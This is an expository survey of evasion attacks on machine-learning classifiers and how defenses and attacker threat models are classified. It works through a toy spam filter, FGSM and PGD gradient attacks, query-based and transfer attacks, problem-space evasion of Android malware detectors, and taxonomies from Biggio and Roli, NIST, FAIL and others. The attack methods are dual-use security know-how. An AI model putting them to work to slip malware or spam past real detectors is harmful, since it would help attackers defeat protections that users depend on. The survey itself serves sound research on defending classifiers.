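# Defenses against evasion attacks on machine-learning classifiers: how they are classified and what they assume about attackers

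## Evasion attacks and what counts as a defense

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label an email "spam" or "legitimate", label a PDF file "malicious" or "harmless", or identify which of many kinds of object a photograph shows. In machine learning, a training procedure derives the sorting rule from examples that people have already labeled. An evasion attack is a change to an input, made after training, that causes the classifier to misclassify it. The altered input is called an adversarial example. A spammer who misspells "free" to get past a filter is carrying out an evasion attack, and so is someone who puts stickers on a road sign so that a vision system misreads it.

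A defense is a change to the classification system meant to make evasion attacks fail, or at least require more effort from the attacker. Researchers have proposed many defenses, and other researchers have broken most of them, often quickly. How effective a defense appears depends heavily on how its designers measured the attack.

### A filter with three features

Take a spam filter that computes three numbers, or features, from each message: how often "free" occurs, how often "meeting" occurs, and how thick the exclamation marks are on the page, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Training has settled on weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 for them. The filter multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results and subtracts 1:

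g(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 1

g(x) is the message's score. The filter sends a message to the spam folder if its score is positive and lets it through if its score is negative. The points where the score is zero form the decision boundary, which for this filter is a plane. A message with features (0.9, 0, 0.4) scores 1.8 + 0.2 − 1 = 1.0, so the filter marks it as spam.

The spammer wants to push that score below zero with as little rewriting as possible. The gradient lists how fast the score rises as each feature rises. For a linear filter like this one, it is the list of weights, (2, −1, 0.5), for every message. The spammer therefore lowers the score by using "free" less, "meeting" more, and fewer exclamation marks. If every feature moves by ε in its useful direction, the score falls by 2ε + ε + 0.5ε = 3.5ε. It reaches zero when ε = 1.0 / 3.5, or about 0.29, and any larger ε gets the message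 delivered.

A neural network computes its score through many layers, so its decision boundary is curved and its gradient varies from input to input. The attacker can still compute the gradient by backpropagation, as in training, and use it to choose how to change the input.

### How large is a change?

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, put the attacker's problem formally. Given an input x, find an x' that the classifier gets wrong, subject to

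D(x, x') ≤ ε

where D measures how far apart two inputs are and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). The definition rests on an assumption that small changes under D leave the true class alone, so that a classifier which changes its answer must be in error.

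Most of the literature takes D from a family of measures called norms. The choice matters even for the toy filter, since each norm makes a different edit the cheapest:

| Norm | What it measures | Cheapest change that reaches the boundary | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | the largest change to any single feature | (−0.29, +0.29, −0.29) | 0.29 |
| ℓ2 | straight-line distance | (−0.38, +0.19, −0.10) | 0.44 |
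| ℓ1 | the sum of all the changes, ignoring sign | (−0.50, 0, 0) | 0.50 |

An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every feature slightly, while an ℓ1 budget favors putting all the change into the feature with the largest weight. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, describes how these attacks look on photographs: ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks appear as a faint blur over the whole picture, and ℓ1 attacks as scattered, strongly altered pixels, like salt and pepper. For features that are either on or off, researchers often use ℓ0, which counts how many features changed.

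Some features may cost an attacker more to change than others. A spammer offering something free, for example, can hardly drop the word "free". *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) gives each feature its own cost and shows that, against a linear classifier with continuous features, the lowest-cost evasion changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. If changing "free" costs five times as much as changing any other feature, its ratio drops to 2/5, below the 1/1 of "meeting", so the spammer does best to keep "free" and add mentions of "meeting".

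Evasion looks difficult with only three features, since 0.29 is a large change on a scale of 0 to 1. With 300 features whose weights have the same average size, changing the score by the same 1.0 would take a change of only about 0.003 per feature. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that image classifiers are so fragile because the effect on the score grows with the number of features, while the largest change to any one feature stays the same.

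The changes have to line up with the weights, though. Random noise pushes some features the right way and others the wrong way, so on average its effects cancel. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared random noise with crafted changes on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Noise that left the digits hardly readable to people still left accuracy at 51%, while crafted changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced it to zero.

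### One step or many

Training works by lowering a loss, written L(θ, x, y), which is large when a model with parameters θ gives little credence to the correct label y. An attacker can turn this around by holding θ fixed and changing x to raise the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed doing so in a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and "sign" keeps only the direction of each of its entries, so every feature changes by the full ε. On the spam filter, this gives the equal change worked out above. For a two-class linear model, no other change within the same ℓ∞ budget increases the loss more. The error rate of one such model, trained to tell 3s from 7s, rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, with pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, though people could still read the altered digits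 easily.

On a neural network FGSM is only an approximation, because the gradient at the starting point becomes a poorer guide the further the input moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which moves the input back to the nearest allowed point whenever a step leaves the budget. Attackers usually start from a random point inside the budget and may repeat the run from several random points.

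*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) shows how much the extra steps matter. The paper reports attacks on a network trained to resist them. The test images came from CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, and each pixel value could change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, but only 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the network's accuracy under attack by about ten points compared with twenty-step PGD.

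Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. This is decent evidence about the networks they examined, but Carlini and colleagues warn that no attack is strongest against every model, and a defense that interferes with gradients can make PGD fail where another method succeeds.

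### Robust accuracy and the security evaluation curve

The CIFAR-10 percentages are examples of robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Accuracy under the worst change the budget allows would be more informative, but computing it exactly is usually intractable, and any real attack gives only an upper bound on it. Random testing is no substitute, since a million random trials of a system that fails one time in a billion have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure.

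Testing at a single attack budget can also mislead. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against attack strength, which they call a security evaluation curve. The curve starts at the classifier's accuracy without an attack and shows how steeply accuracy falls as the budget grows. The curves of two classifiers may cross, so the one that is more accurate without an attack can be less accurate under a strong one. For example, Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network for a budget of 0.3. It kept 89.3% accuracy against their strongest attack at that budget, but its accuracy dropped sharply at slightly larger budgets.

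The budget on the horizontal axis can be a count of added keywords instead of a distance between images, as in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013). The paper attacks detectors that identify malicious PDF files by counting keywords in a file's structure. Removing content from a PDF tends to corrupt it, while adding content is easy, so the attack only adds keywords. Five to ten were enough to get malicious files past a linear detector almost every time. Neural networks appeared far more robust until Biggio and colleagues changed the attack to also make the file resemble legitimate ones. The original attack had stalled because the networks' scores were nearly flat far from the boundary. Much of the apparent robustness was therefore due to the weakness of the original attack, and a curve drawn from that attack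 alone would have overstated how robust the networks were.

Attacks also differ in how far past the boundary they try to go. A minimal attack looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary, as in the table above. A maximum-confidence attack uses the whole budget to get as far past the boundary as it can. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, the spammer can bring the toy filter's score down to 1.0 − 3.5 × 0.4 = −0.4. If the filter's owner tightens the threshold by 0.1, the filter catches a message that scores zero but still misses the one at −0.4.

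For this reason Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They add that an average minimum distance gives no worst-case assurance. This criticism applies more to the average than to the individual distances. As Carlini and colleagues point out, sorting the inputs by the smallest change that causes each to be misclassified gives the classifier's accuracy at every perturbation size.

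### Poisoning, and where the subject came from

An evasion attack leaves the trained model unchanged, whereas a poisoning attack corrupts the training, usually by adding examples to the training data. For example, a spammer can send junk mail full of ordinary business words so that a filter retrained on it starts blocking legitimate mail. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, separates the two by the stage at which the attacker acts. In a backdoor attack, the attacker acts at both stages, planting a pattern during training and later adding it to an input to trigger the error. Defenses against poisoning concern the training data and are a separate subject.

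Spam drove the early research. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated filtering as a game. They computed which changes would get a spam message classed as innocent with the least effort, then retrained the filter to expect them. They assumed a spammer who knew the filter completely. Lowd and Meek dropped that assumption a year later and showed how an attacker could find evasions of linear filters that took close to the least effort, by sending test messages and seeing how they were classified. In 2013 two groups independently turned to gradients. Biggio and colleagues wanted to evade nonlinear malware detectors. Szegedy and colleagues were trying to understand what deep networks learn, and found that changes too small to see could make a network label almost any picture as an ostrich. They coined the term "adversarial examples", and the fast gradient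 sign method (FGSM) followed in 2014. Many later papers date the whole field from this work, which Biggio and Roli dispute because spam researchers had met much the same problem a decade earlier.

### What a defense has to claim

The claim "our filter is robust to adversarial examples" is too vague to test. On one reading it is trivially false, because an attacker who can rewrite the entire message will always get through, and on others no experiment could contradict it. Carlini and colleagues therefore treat the threat model as part of the defense. The threat model specifies the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows (anything from the filter's verdicts to every weight) and which changes the attacker may make. An attack breaks the defense only if it stays within this threat model. If a defense is claimed to withstand ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, an ℓ∞ attack that exceeds that limit may show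 that the claim has little practical value, but it does not break the defense.

Norm budgets are convenient but often unrealistic threat models. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimization. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them by arguing that a model that fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. That argument seems right for images but is weaker for malware and network traffic, where, as NIST notes, attacks borrowed from the image setting tend to produce files or traffic that could not exist.

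To support the claim, designers also need to report both robust accuracy and accuracy on unaltered inputs. Robust accuracy alone is not enough, because a filter that blocks every message is impossible to evade but useless. Mądry and colleagues saw something close to this when they trained very small networks against PGD and the networks ended up giving every image the same label.

Some reported accuracies are mathematically impossible. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform gray square, so no classifier can beat guessing at that budget. Mądry and colleagues found an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 after testing only against FGSM, a single-step attack. Carlini and colleagues list simple checks that would catch such a result: accuracy should never rise as the attacker's budget grows,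 multi-step attacks should outperform single-step ones, and an attack with no budget limit should always succeed.

A testable claim about the CIFAR-10 network would be that its accuracy on the test images stays at or above 45% against an attacker who knows every weight and may change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. An attack that lowers accuracy to 44% within those limits would refute the claim. Mądry and colleagues published their code and invited outsiders to try such attacks.

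## What a defense can assume about its attacker

The claim about the CIFAR-10 network assumes an attacker who knows every weight and can change every pixel, but only by a small amount. A spammer usually cannot look up the filter's weights and can change the filter's features only indirectly, by editing an email. However, the spammer's edits don't have to be small.

The three parts of a threat model (the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability) can vary independently. For instance, a malware author may own a copy of a detector and know everything about it, but be unable to remove the code that triggers detection, because the malware needs that code to run.

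Biggio and Roli define the attacker's goal by the kind of harm the attacker wants, on which inputs, and through which error. Evasion normally violates a system's integrity, meaning that malicious input gets through while the system keeps working for everyone else. Attacks on availability shut legitimate users out, and attacks on privacy extract information about the system or its users. Biggio and Roli call an attack "targeted" when the attacker is after particular samples or users. Carlini and colleagues use the same word for an attack that seeks one particular wrong answer, which Biggio and Roli call "error-specific".

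### The knowledge tuple

Biggio and Roli write the attacker's knowledge as a tuple, an ordered list of four items:

θ = (D, X, f, w)

This θ is the attacker's knowledge, not the model parameters θ in the loss. D is the training data, X the feature set, f the learning algorithm and the objective it minimizes, and w the trained parameters. For the toy spam filter, D is the collection of labeled messages, X the three measurements, f a linear classifier with its training procedure, and w the weights 2, −1 and 0.5 with the constant −1. A hat over a letter means the attacker has to estimate or replace that item.

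| Case | Tuple | What the attacker lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge (white-box) | (D, X, f, w) | nothing |
| Limited knowledge with surrogate data (gray-box) | (D̂, X, f, ŵ) | the training data and the weights |
| Limited knowledge with a surrogate learner (gray-box) | (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ) | the learning algorithm as well |
| Zero knowledge (black-box) | (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ) | exact knowledge of any item |

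Training produces w from D and f, so the hats on D and w appear together. An attacker without the training data collects similar data and trains a classifier of the same kind on it, obtaining ŵ. The attacker can compute gradients freely on this surrogate model. An attacker who does not know f trains some other kind of classifier. Biggio and Roli also include in this group an attacker who knows the algorithm but finds it too hard to optimize against, and so prepares the attack on an easier model.

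Biggio and colleagues add that the labels for the surrogate's training data should come from the target where possible. If a spam filter wrongly passes messages about lotteries, for example, a surrogate trained on the filter's labels can learn the same mistake, while one trained on the true labels will tend not to.

Attackers rarely have perfect knowledge of a classifier in practice. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware detection, acknowledges that attackers are unlikely to obtain the trained weights, and uses perfect knowledge as an upper bound on the damage that less informed attackers could do. The reliability of that bound depends on the attack used to estimate it, because an attacker who knows everything but searches poorly can do less damage than the classifier allows.

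"Zero knowledge" is an exaggeration, as Biggio and Roli themselves point out. Anyone attacking a classifier of animal pictures knows that it was trained on animal pictures and takes pixels as input. A malware author needs to know at least whether the detector examines a program's code or its behavior when run. Adding code that never executes may fool the first kind of detector but has no effect on the second.

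### Other ways to describe partial knowledge

NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attackers into three broad bands by what they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including any defenses. A black-box attacker has minimal knowledge or none, but may be able to send the model inputs and see its outputs. A gray-box attacker falls anywhere in between. The taxonomy goes furthest beyond the tuple by also listing attackers' capabilities, including query access and control over the training data, the model, the test inputs and the source code. Biggio and Roli treat query access as a source of knowledge, but classifying it as a capability has a practical advantage because a company can limit queries.

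The gray-box category is very broad. Vassilev and colleagues include both an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters and one who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data. These two differ greatly in the evasion attacks they can run. PGD needs the parameters but not the training data, so for evasion, an attacker who lacks only the data can do everything a white-box attacker can.

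Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, wanted a finer description because papers were using "black-box" inconsistently. One paper's black-box attacker knew all the features, while another's had only the raw data. Their FAIL model has four dimensions:

- **Features:** which features can the attacker read?
- **Algorithm:** how much does the attacker know about the learning algorithm and its parameters?
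- **Instances:** which training examples does the attacker have?
- **Leverage:** which features can the attacker change?

FAIL adds a distinction between the features an attacker can read and those the attacker can change. A commercial malware detector might use the system calls a program makes, which the program's author can see and change, together with a reputation score for the file, which the author may not know about. An attacker may also be able to see a watermark on an image but not change it. FAIL can express degrees, such as an attacker who can change 41% of the pixels. It has no dimension for queries, though, and treats their number as a limit separate from its four dimensions.

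In *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) represent each piece of an attacker's knowledge as an oracle, a concept borrowed from cryptography for a formal device that returns a given kind of information on request. They group the oracles into four categories, covering the model, the data, the training procedure and the defense. One oracle dominates another if an attacker who has the first could work out whatever the second returns. Parameters dominate scores, because an attacker with the parameters can run the model. Scores dominate labels, because the label is the class with the highest score. Neither the architecture nor the labels dominate the other, because an attacker who has only one of them cannot work out the other.

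The result is a partial order, in which some attackers are stronger than others and some pairs cannot be ranked. Neither the NIST bands nor the tuple has such a rule for comparing attackers. Each query oracle also records how many queries are left, so the framework distinguishes an attacker with ten queries from one with ten thousand. The framework has no category for features, which is natural for image classification, where the features are the pixels. FAIL is therefore better suited to a malware detector with undisclosed features, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum's oracles are better suited to an image classifier behind a paid interface.

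### Knowing about the defense

An attacker can know a classifier perfectly without knowing that a detector is screening its inputs. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors against three kinds of attacker that differed only in what they knew about the detector. The zero-knowledge attacker has the classifier but is unaware of the detector. The limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's type and training method, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data. The perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's parameters.

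One defense retrained the network with an extra class for adversarial examples. On MNIST digits, it caught 98.5% of the examples made by the unaware attacker, but the fully informed attacker succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger on average. The unaware attacker already knew the original classifier completely, so a description of attacker knowledge that covered only that classifier would not have distinguished the two attackers.

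"Zero-knowledge" has two nearly opposite meanings. In Biggio and Roli's scheme, a zero-knowledge attacker does not know the classifier's weights, while in Carlini and Wagner's the attacker knows all the weights but is unaware of the defense. Carlini and Wagner credit their three attackers to the 2013 paper by Biggio and colleagues, but that paper describes only two, one with perfect and one with limited knowledge of the classifier. The 2019 review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* repeats Carlini and Wagner's meaning. Another review, *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), avoids the confusion by listing knowledge of the detector separately from knowledge of the classifier.

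Papers also differ in what they mean by a "black-box" attacker. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of defenses that compress images to remove adversarial changes, a black-box attacker does not know that the defense exists but may use the classifier's gradients. In *Divided We Fall* (2025), which proposes a defense combining several models, a black-box attacker also does not know of any defense but sees only the system's outputs.

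| Term | Used by | What the attacker has of the classifier | What the attacker knows of the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge | Biggio and Roli | answers to queries and a general idea of the task | not specified |
| Zero-knowledge | Carlini and Wagner | everything | nothing |
| Black-box | Vassilev and colleagues | answers to queries at most | not specified separately |
| Black-box | *Keep It Real* | gradients or outputs | nothing |
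| Black-box | *Divided We Fall* | outputs only | nothing |

Among the general frameworks, Fenaux and Kerschbaum's covers knowledge of the defense most fully. In it, an attacker may know the defense and its parameters, know the defense but not its parameters, or have only a list of defenses that might be in use. The tuple has no element for this knowledge. Writing f̂ for the undefended classifier would not distinguish an attacker who knows it is only an approximation from one who mistakes it for the real system. Only the first has a reason to leave a safety margin or look for the defense.

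Few attack papers consider whether the attacker knows about a defense. Fenaux and Kerschbaum gathered 83 papers on attacks against image classifiers, mostly recent, and found none that used information about a defense. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defense. They say that stopping such an attacker is the bare minimum and gives no reason to expect the defense to withstand further attacks.

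### How queries and transfer replace knowledge

An attacker who doesn't know a model's weights can often still recover the information they would provide. A score-based attack does this using the scores the model returns. The toy spam filter gives the message (0.9, 0, 0.4) a score of 1.0. If the spammer raises the first feature by 0.01 and the score becomes 1.02, the first weight must be 2. Two more queries, one for each remaining feature, reveal the other weights, so a black-box attacker has white-box knowledge of this filter after four queries.

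Probing a neural network takes more queries because its gradient changes from input to input. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, so estimating one gradient by testing each value in turn takes 3,073 queries. Attackers reduce this number by estimating the gradient from random directions or by searching without a gradient. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier.

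A decision-based attack needs only the classifier's labels. The spammer can lower the first feature until the label changes from "spam" to "legitimate", which happens at 0.4, where the message lies on the decision boundary. Adding 0.1 to "meeting" moves the message off the boundary, and adding 0.05 to "free" brings it back, so the weight of "meeting" must be −1/2 times that of "free". The same test on the exclamation marks gives a ratio of 1/4. The spammer can't learn the size of the weights from labels, but needs only their signs and ratios. Each search takes about ten queries if the spammer halves the interval every time and stops at an accuracy of 0.001. Similar attacks on neural networks start from an input that the model already misclassifies and move along a curved boundary.

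More detailed answers do not always lead to stronger attacks in practice. In *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 attacks and found only one designed for a model that returns scores for its top few classes, although many commercial services do this. They built a better one, which clearly beat the earlier attack when both could see the top score and make up to 100,000 queries, but an attack that used only the labels mostly beat theirs. An attacker who sees scores can ignore them, so the extra information cannot have made the task harder, and the attacks that had it were not using it well.

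Some attackers cannot query the target model at all. Suya and colleagues give the example of someone who writes malware without being able to query the victim's scanner. This attacker has to make adversarial examples on a surrogate model and rely on transfer, meaning that the examples also fool the target. Transfer can work even when the surrogate is a poor copy. A surrogate spam filter with weights 1.5, −1.2 and 0.1 would get many scores wrong, but all three weights have the same signs as the real filter's, so FGSM produces the same change on both. However, the spammer cannot reliably use the surrogate to work out how large the change has to be.

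Attackers can also use queries to build a surrogate. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), the attacker queries the target to label a small set of inputs and trains a surrogate on them. The attacker then creates new inputs in the directions where the surrogate's output changes fastest, asks the target to label those, and retrains. The aim is to copy the target's decision boundary, and the surrogate need not be especially accurate. Each round doubles the number of inputs, so n starting inputs grow to n·2^ρ after ρ rounds. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) limits this growth by adding only κ inputs per round after the first σ rounds, for a total of n·2^σ + κ(ρ − σ). With 100 starting inputs and ten rounds, adding only 400 inputs per round after the third reduces the total from 102,400 queries to 3,600.

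How well transfer works depends heavily on the attack. Suciu and colleagues tried a targeted attack on a small network for MNIST digits and compared its success rates on the attacker's surrogate and on the real network. Both were 80% when the attacker had full knowledge, but an attacker with less knowledge would have greatly overestimated the attack's success. When the surrogate had one layer too few, the attack succeeded 99% of the time on the surrogate and 10% on the real network. With 70% of the training data, the rates were 93% and 18%. Hiding the outer part of the images from the attacker lowered real success further, to 3% and 7% in two versions of the test, while success on the surrogate was 67% and 86%.

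Later attacks built for transfer did much better. Fenaux and Kerschbaum compared published results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Three attacks that used the training data and training procedure, but only a list of possible architectures, produced error rates of 72%, 80% and 93% on undefended networks. A fourth reached only 19%, on a single network. The attacks did not cause all of these errors, since the networks got about a quarter of unaltered images wrong. These attackers also accepted any wrong answer, which is easier than forcing a particular one. The low rates that Suciu and colleagues measured therefore do not show that hiding part of a system is enough to protect it. The effect of hiding information also depends heavily on the model. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) tested attacks on a regression model instead of a classifier. An attacker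 without the training data and the model's prior assumptions did as well as a fully informed one for small changes, but clearly worse for larger ones.

### Changing features and changing real objects

Norm budgets describe an attacker's capability in feature space, which contains the numbers a classifier receives. Real attackers work in problem space, where the objects are emails, programs or network packets. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues connect the two spaces in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) with a feature mapping φ, which turns an object z into a feature vector x = φ(z). An attacker can compute a change δ that would fool the classifier, but then needs a real object z' whose features are x + δ. Pierazzi and colleagues call finding such an object the inverse feature-mapping problem.

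An attacker can easily give an image the desired features by setting its pixels directly. This is harder for a program, because the function φ that maps programs to features usually has no inverse and no gradient, and there may be no working program with exactly the desired features. An edit meant to change one feature can also change others. If a spam filter measures how often "free" occurs per hundred words, adding a paragraph about meetings raises the "meeting" feature but also lowers the "free" feature. That side effect helps the spammer, but the paragraph could also hurt by adding other words that the filter associates with spam.

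Pierazzi and colleagues replace the norm budget with four constraints. An attack's designer must state which edits are available, what the object must still do afterward, whether it would look plausible to a person inspecting it, and which routine processing the edits must survive. An earlier attack on Android malware detectors failed the last constraint because it added unused permissions to an app's manifest, the file that lists what the app may do, and a simple cleaning step could have removed them.

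"Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space" presents an attack that uses automated software transplantation, which moves working code from one program into another. In tests on about 170,000 apps, the attack evaded both the malware classifier DREBIN and a hardened version of it, and took minutes per app. The paper also reports that limiting the size of the feature change matters less for attacks that modify real programs than for attacks in feature space, because a malware author does not care how many features change as long as the malware still runs.

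A norm budget can therefore allow feature vectors that no real program could have, while ruling out large, harmless additions that such attackers could easily make. Attacks in problem space also need checking. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), existing problem-space attacks on network traffic had not been tested to see whether the altered traffic could still do its damage.

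Limiting which features an attacker can change may greatly reduce the attack's success or have no effect. Suciu and colleagues gave their MNIST attacker full knowledge but discarded any changes near the edges of the image. The attack's actual success rate was 4% when 18% of the pixels could be changed and 34% when 41% could. With 62% of the pixels, it was 80%, the same as with no restriction.

### Three borderline attackers

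Biggio and Roli, like NIST, call an attacker gray-box if it knows the architecture but not the weights. Mądry and colleagues, however, described as "black-box" an attack prepared on an independently trained copy of their network. According to Fenaux and Kerschbaum, that attacker had the architecture, the training data and the training procedure. In the tuple this would be (D, X, f, ŵ), which is none of the four named cases. It differs from perfect knowledge by little more than the random choices made during training. An attacker with the same architecture and only a handful of similar images is in a much weaker position, so a threat model should state what data the attacker has as well as whether it knows the architecture.

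A defense may also make random choices. Suppose the spam filter adds a new random number between −0.2 and 0.2 to each score, and the spammer knows this range but not the number drawn. The spammer can aim for a score just below −0.2, which gets through whatever number is drawn. This raises the change needed per feature modestly, from 0.29 to about 0.34. Carlini and colleagues count this spammer as fully informed, which seems right, because the filter doesn't draw the number until the message arrives.

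An attacker may be able to learn a fixed secret through queries. If a spam filter adds the same hidden 0.2 to every score it returns, a spammer who knows the weights expects 1.0, sees 1.2 and learns the secret from one query. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it through queries. In Fenaux and Kerschbaum's terms, a spammer who has not yet found the hidden number is only partially aware of the defense.

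An attacker who sees only labels, which Biggio and Roli call zero-knowledge and NIST calls black-box, can be stronger than those names suggest. In Fenaux and Kerschbaum's comparison, a label-only attack caused errors on 99.5% of images on undefended ImageNet networks, more than any of the transfer attacks, although the ranking is rough because the attacks used different norms and budgets. This attacker is limited by the number of labels they can collect. A spammer with a test account on the same mail service can collect them until the provider intervenes, and someone who owns a device with the model locked inside a secure chip can collect them indefinitely.

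## How the published taxonomies sort defenses

A mail provider can defend its spam filter by limiting how many test messages an account may send, or by retraining the filter on disguised spam. The limit slows a spammer who needs to see how the filter labels test messages, but does nothing against one who has a copy of the filter. Retraining may hinder both, but mostly when they use the kinds of disguise that the training covered. Surveys have proposed at least half a dozen ways to sort such defenses. Each is based on a different question, so the same defense often falls into different categories.

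### Starting from the attack

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, classify attacks first and then look for defenses. They sort attacks along three axes. The first separates causative attacks, or poisoning, from exploratory ones, which include evasion. The second separates attacks on integrity from attacks on availability, and the third separates targeted attacks from indiscriminate ones, which aim at a broad class of inputs. The two options on each axis give eight classes.

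Barreno and colleagues treat each class of attack as a game. In an exploratory attack, the defender first trains a classifier, and the attacker then chooses inputs on which it does badly. The other two axes determine which mistakes harm the defender most.

The taxonomy uses only one of its three axes to sort defenses, separating those against causative attacks from those against exploratory ones. It then divides the exploratory group by whether the attacker can probe the classifier with queries, which is not one of the axes. The grouping ignores whether an attack is targeted and whether it aims at integrity.

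Against an attacker who cannot probe the classifier, Barreno and colleagues suggest keeping the training data secret, using a model too complex for outsiders to reconstruct, and choosing features that are hard to disguise. For example, a filter that matches words inexactly can still recognize "free" when a spammer writes "fr3e". Against an attacker who can probe, the defender can randomize the classifier's answers or cut off feedback. A mail system can stop returning undeliverable messages and loading remote images, since a spammer can use both to learn what happened to a message. Barreno and colleagues expect randomized answers to suit only a few situations, and point out that an attacker can still extract the same information with more work.

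Their advice for the no-probing case mixes a secret training set, which stops helping once the attacker obtains it, with features the attacker cannot change, which help however much the attacker learns.

### Past attacks, future attacks and secrets

Biggio and Roli first divide defenses by timing, then separate those that rely on secrecy from those that don't. Reactive defenses respond to attacks that have already happened. Operators watch for new attacks, retrain the classifier often on recent data, and have experts check its decisions. Some also run honeypots, services left vulnerable on purpose, to collect new spam and malware.

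Image spam is an example of a reactive contest between attackers and defenders. In 2005, spammers began putting their text in images, where text filters could not read it. Defenders responded with fingerprints of known spam images and with software that reads text in images. Spammers then added random noise to the images, and defenders turned to classifiers based on visual features.

Proactive defenses target attacks that have not happened yet. The designer models the attacker, simulates the attacks and adds countermeasures before releasing the system. Biggio and Roli favor this approach, but concede that reactive measures may work better in some applications. Reactive and proactive defenses can involve the same computation. For example, a designer can retrain a spam filter reactively on spam that users have reported or proactively on simulated spam.

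One published taxonomy divides proactive defenses into security by design and security by obscurity. Security by design is meant to hold against an attacker who knows the whole system and so doesn't need to probe it. It includes learning methods that allow for worst-case changes to the inputs, and detectors that reject inputs far from the training data. Security by obscurity depends on hiding information from a gray-box or black-box attacker. The defender may vary when and where the training data is collected, deny access to the classifier, add noise to its outputs or watch for suspicious queries.

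Biggio and Roli also describe how defenses by design change the decision boundary, which withholding data or access does not do. Some leave a margin between the classes that is fitted to a particular kind of noise. Others draw the boundary more tightly around the training data, so that an attacker can no longer use empty regions of feature space that the classifier happened to label "legitimate". A tighter boundary also rejects more legitimate inputs.

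### Correcting the input or raising an alarm

The right response to an altered input depends on the task. A self-driving car needs to correctly read a stop sign covered in stickers. A door controlled by face recognition only needs to stay shut when someone presents a doctored photograph, and identifying the face in the original would serve no purpose.

In their survey *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) divide defenses into robust classification, which tries to give an altered input its correct label, and anomaly detection, which tries to recognize that the input has been altered. The robust classification methods they list scramble or coarsen the features, build robustness into the training objective, or train on adversarial examples. They divide detectors by whether training included examples of attacks, and divide those trained without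 such examples by whether they use an explicit statistical model of normal inputs.

A robust classifier can also serve as a detector if the defender runs it alongside a conventional classifier and raises an alarm when the two disagree. Miller and colleagues object that ordinary mistakes cause disagreements too. Suppose the conventional classifier gets 95% of unaltered inputs right and the robust one gets 87%. Then the conventional classifier is right and the robust one is wrong on at least 8% of unaltered inputs, and each of these disagreements raises a false alarm.

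Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, make nearly the same division under other names. They call a defense proactive if it aims to classify adversarial images correctly and reactive if it aims to detect them. They also sort defenses into six approaches: gradient masking, auxiliary detection models, statistical methods, preprocessing, ensembles of classifiers and proximity measurements. Gradient masking makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

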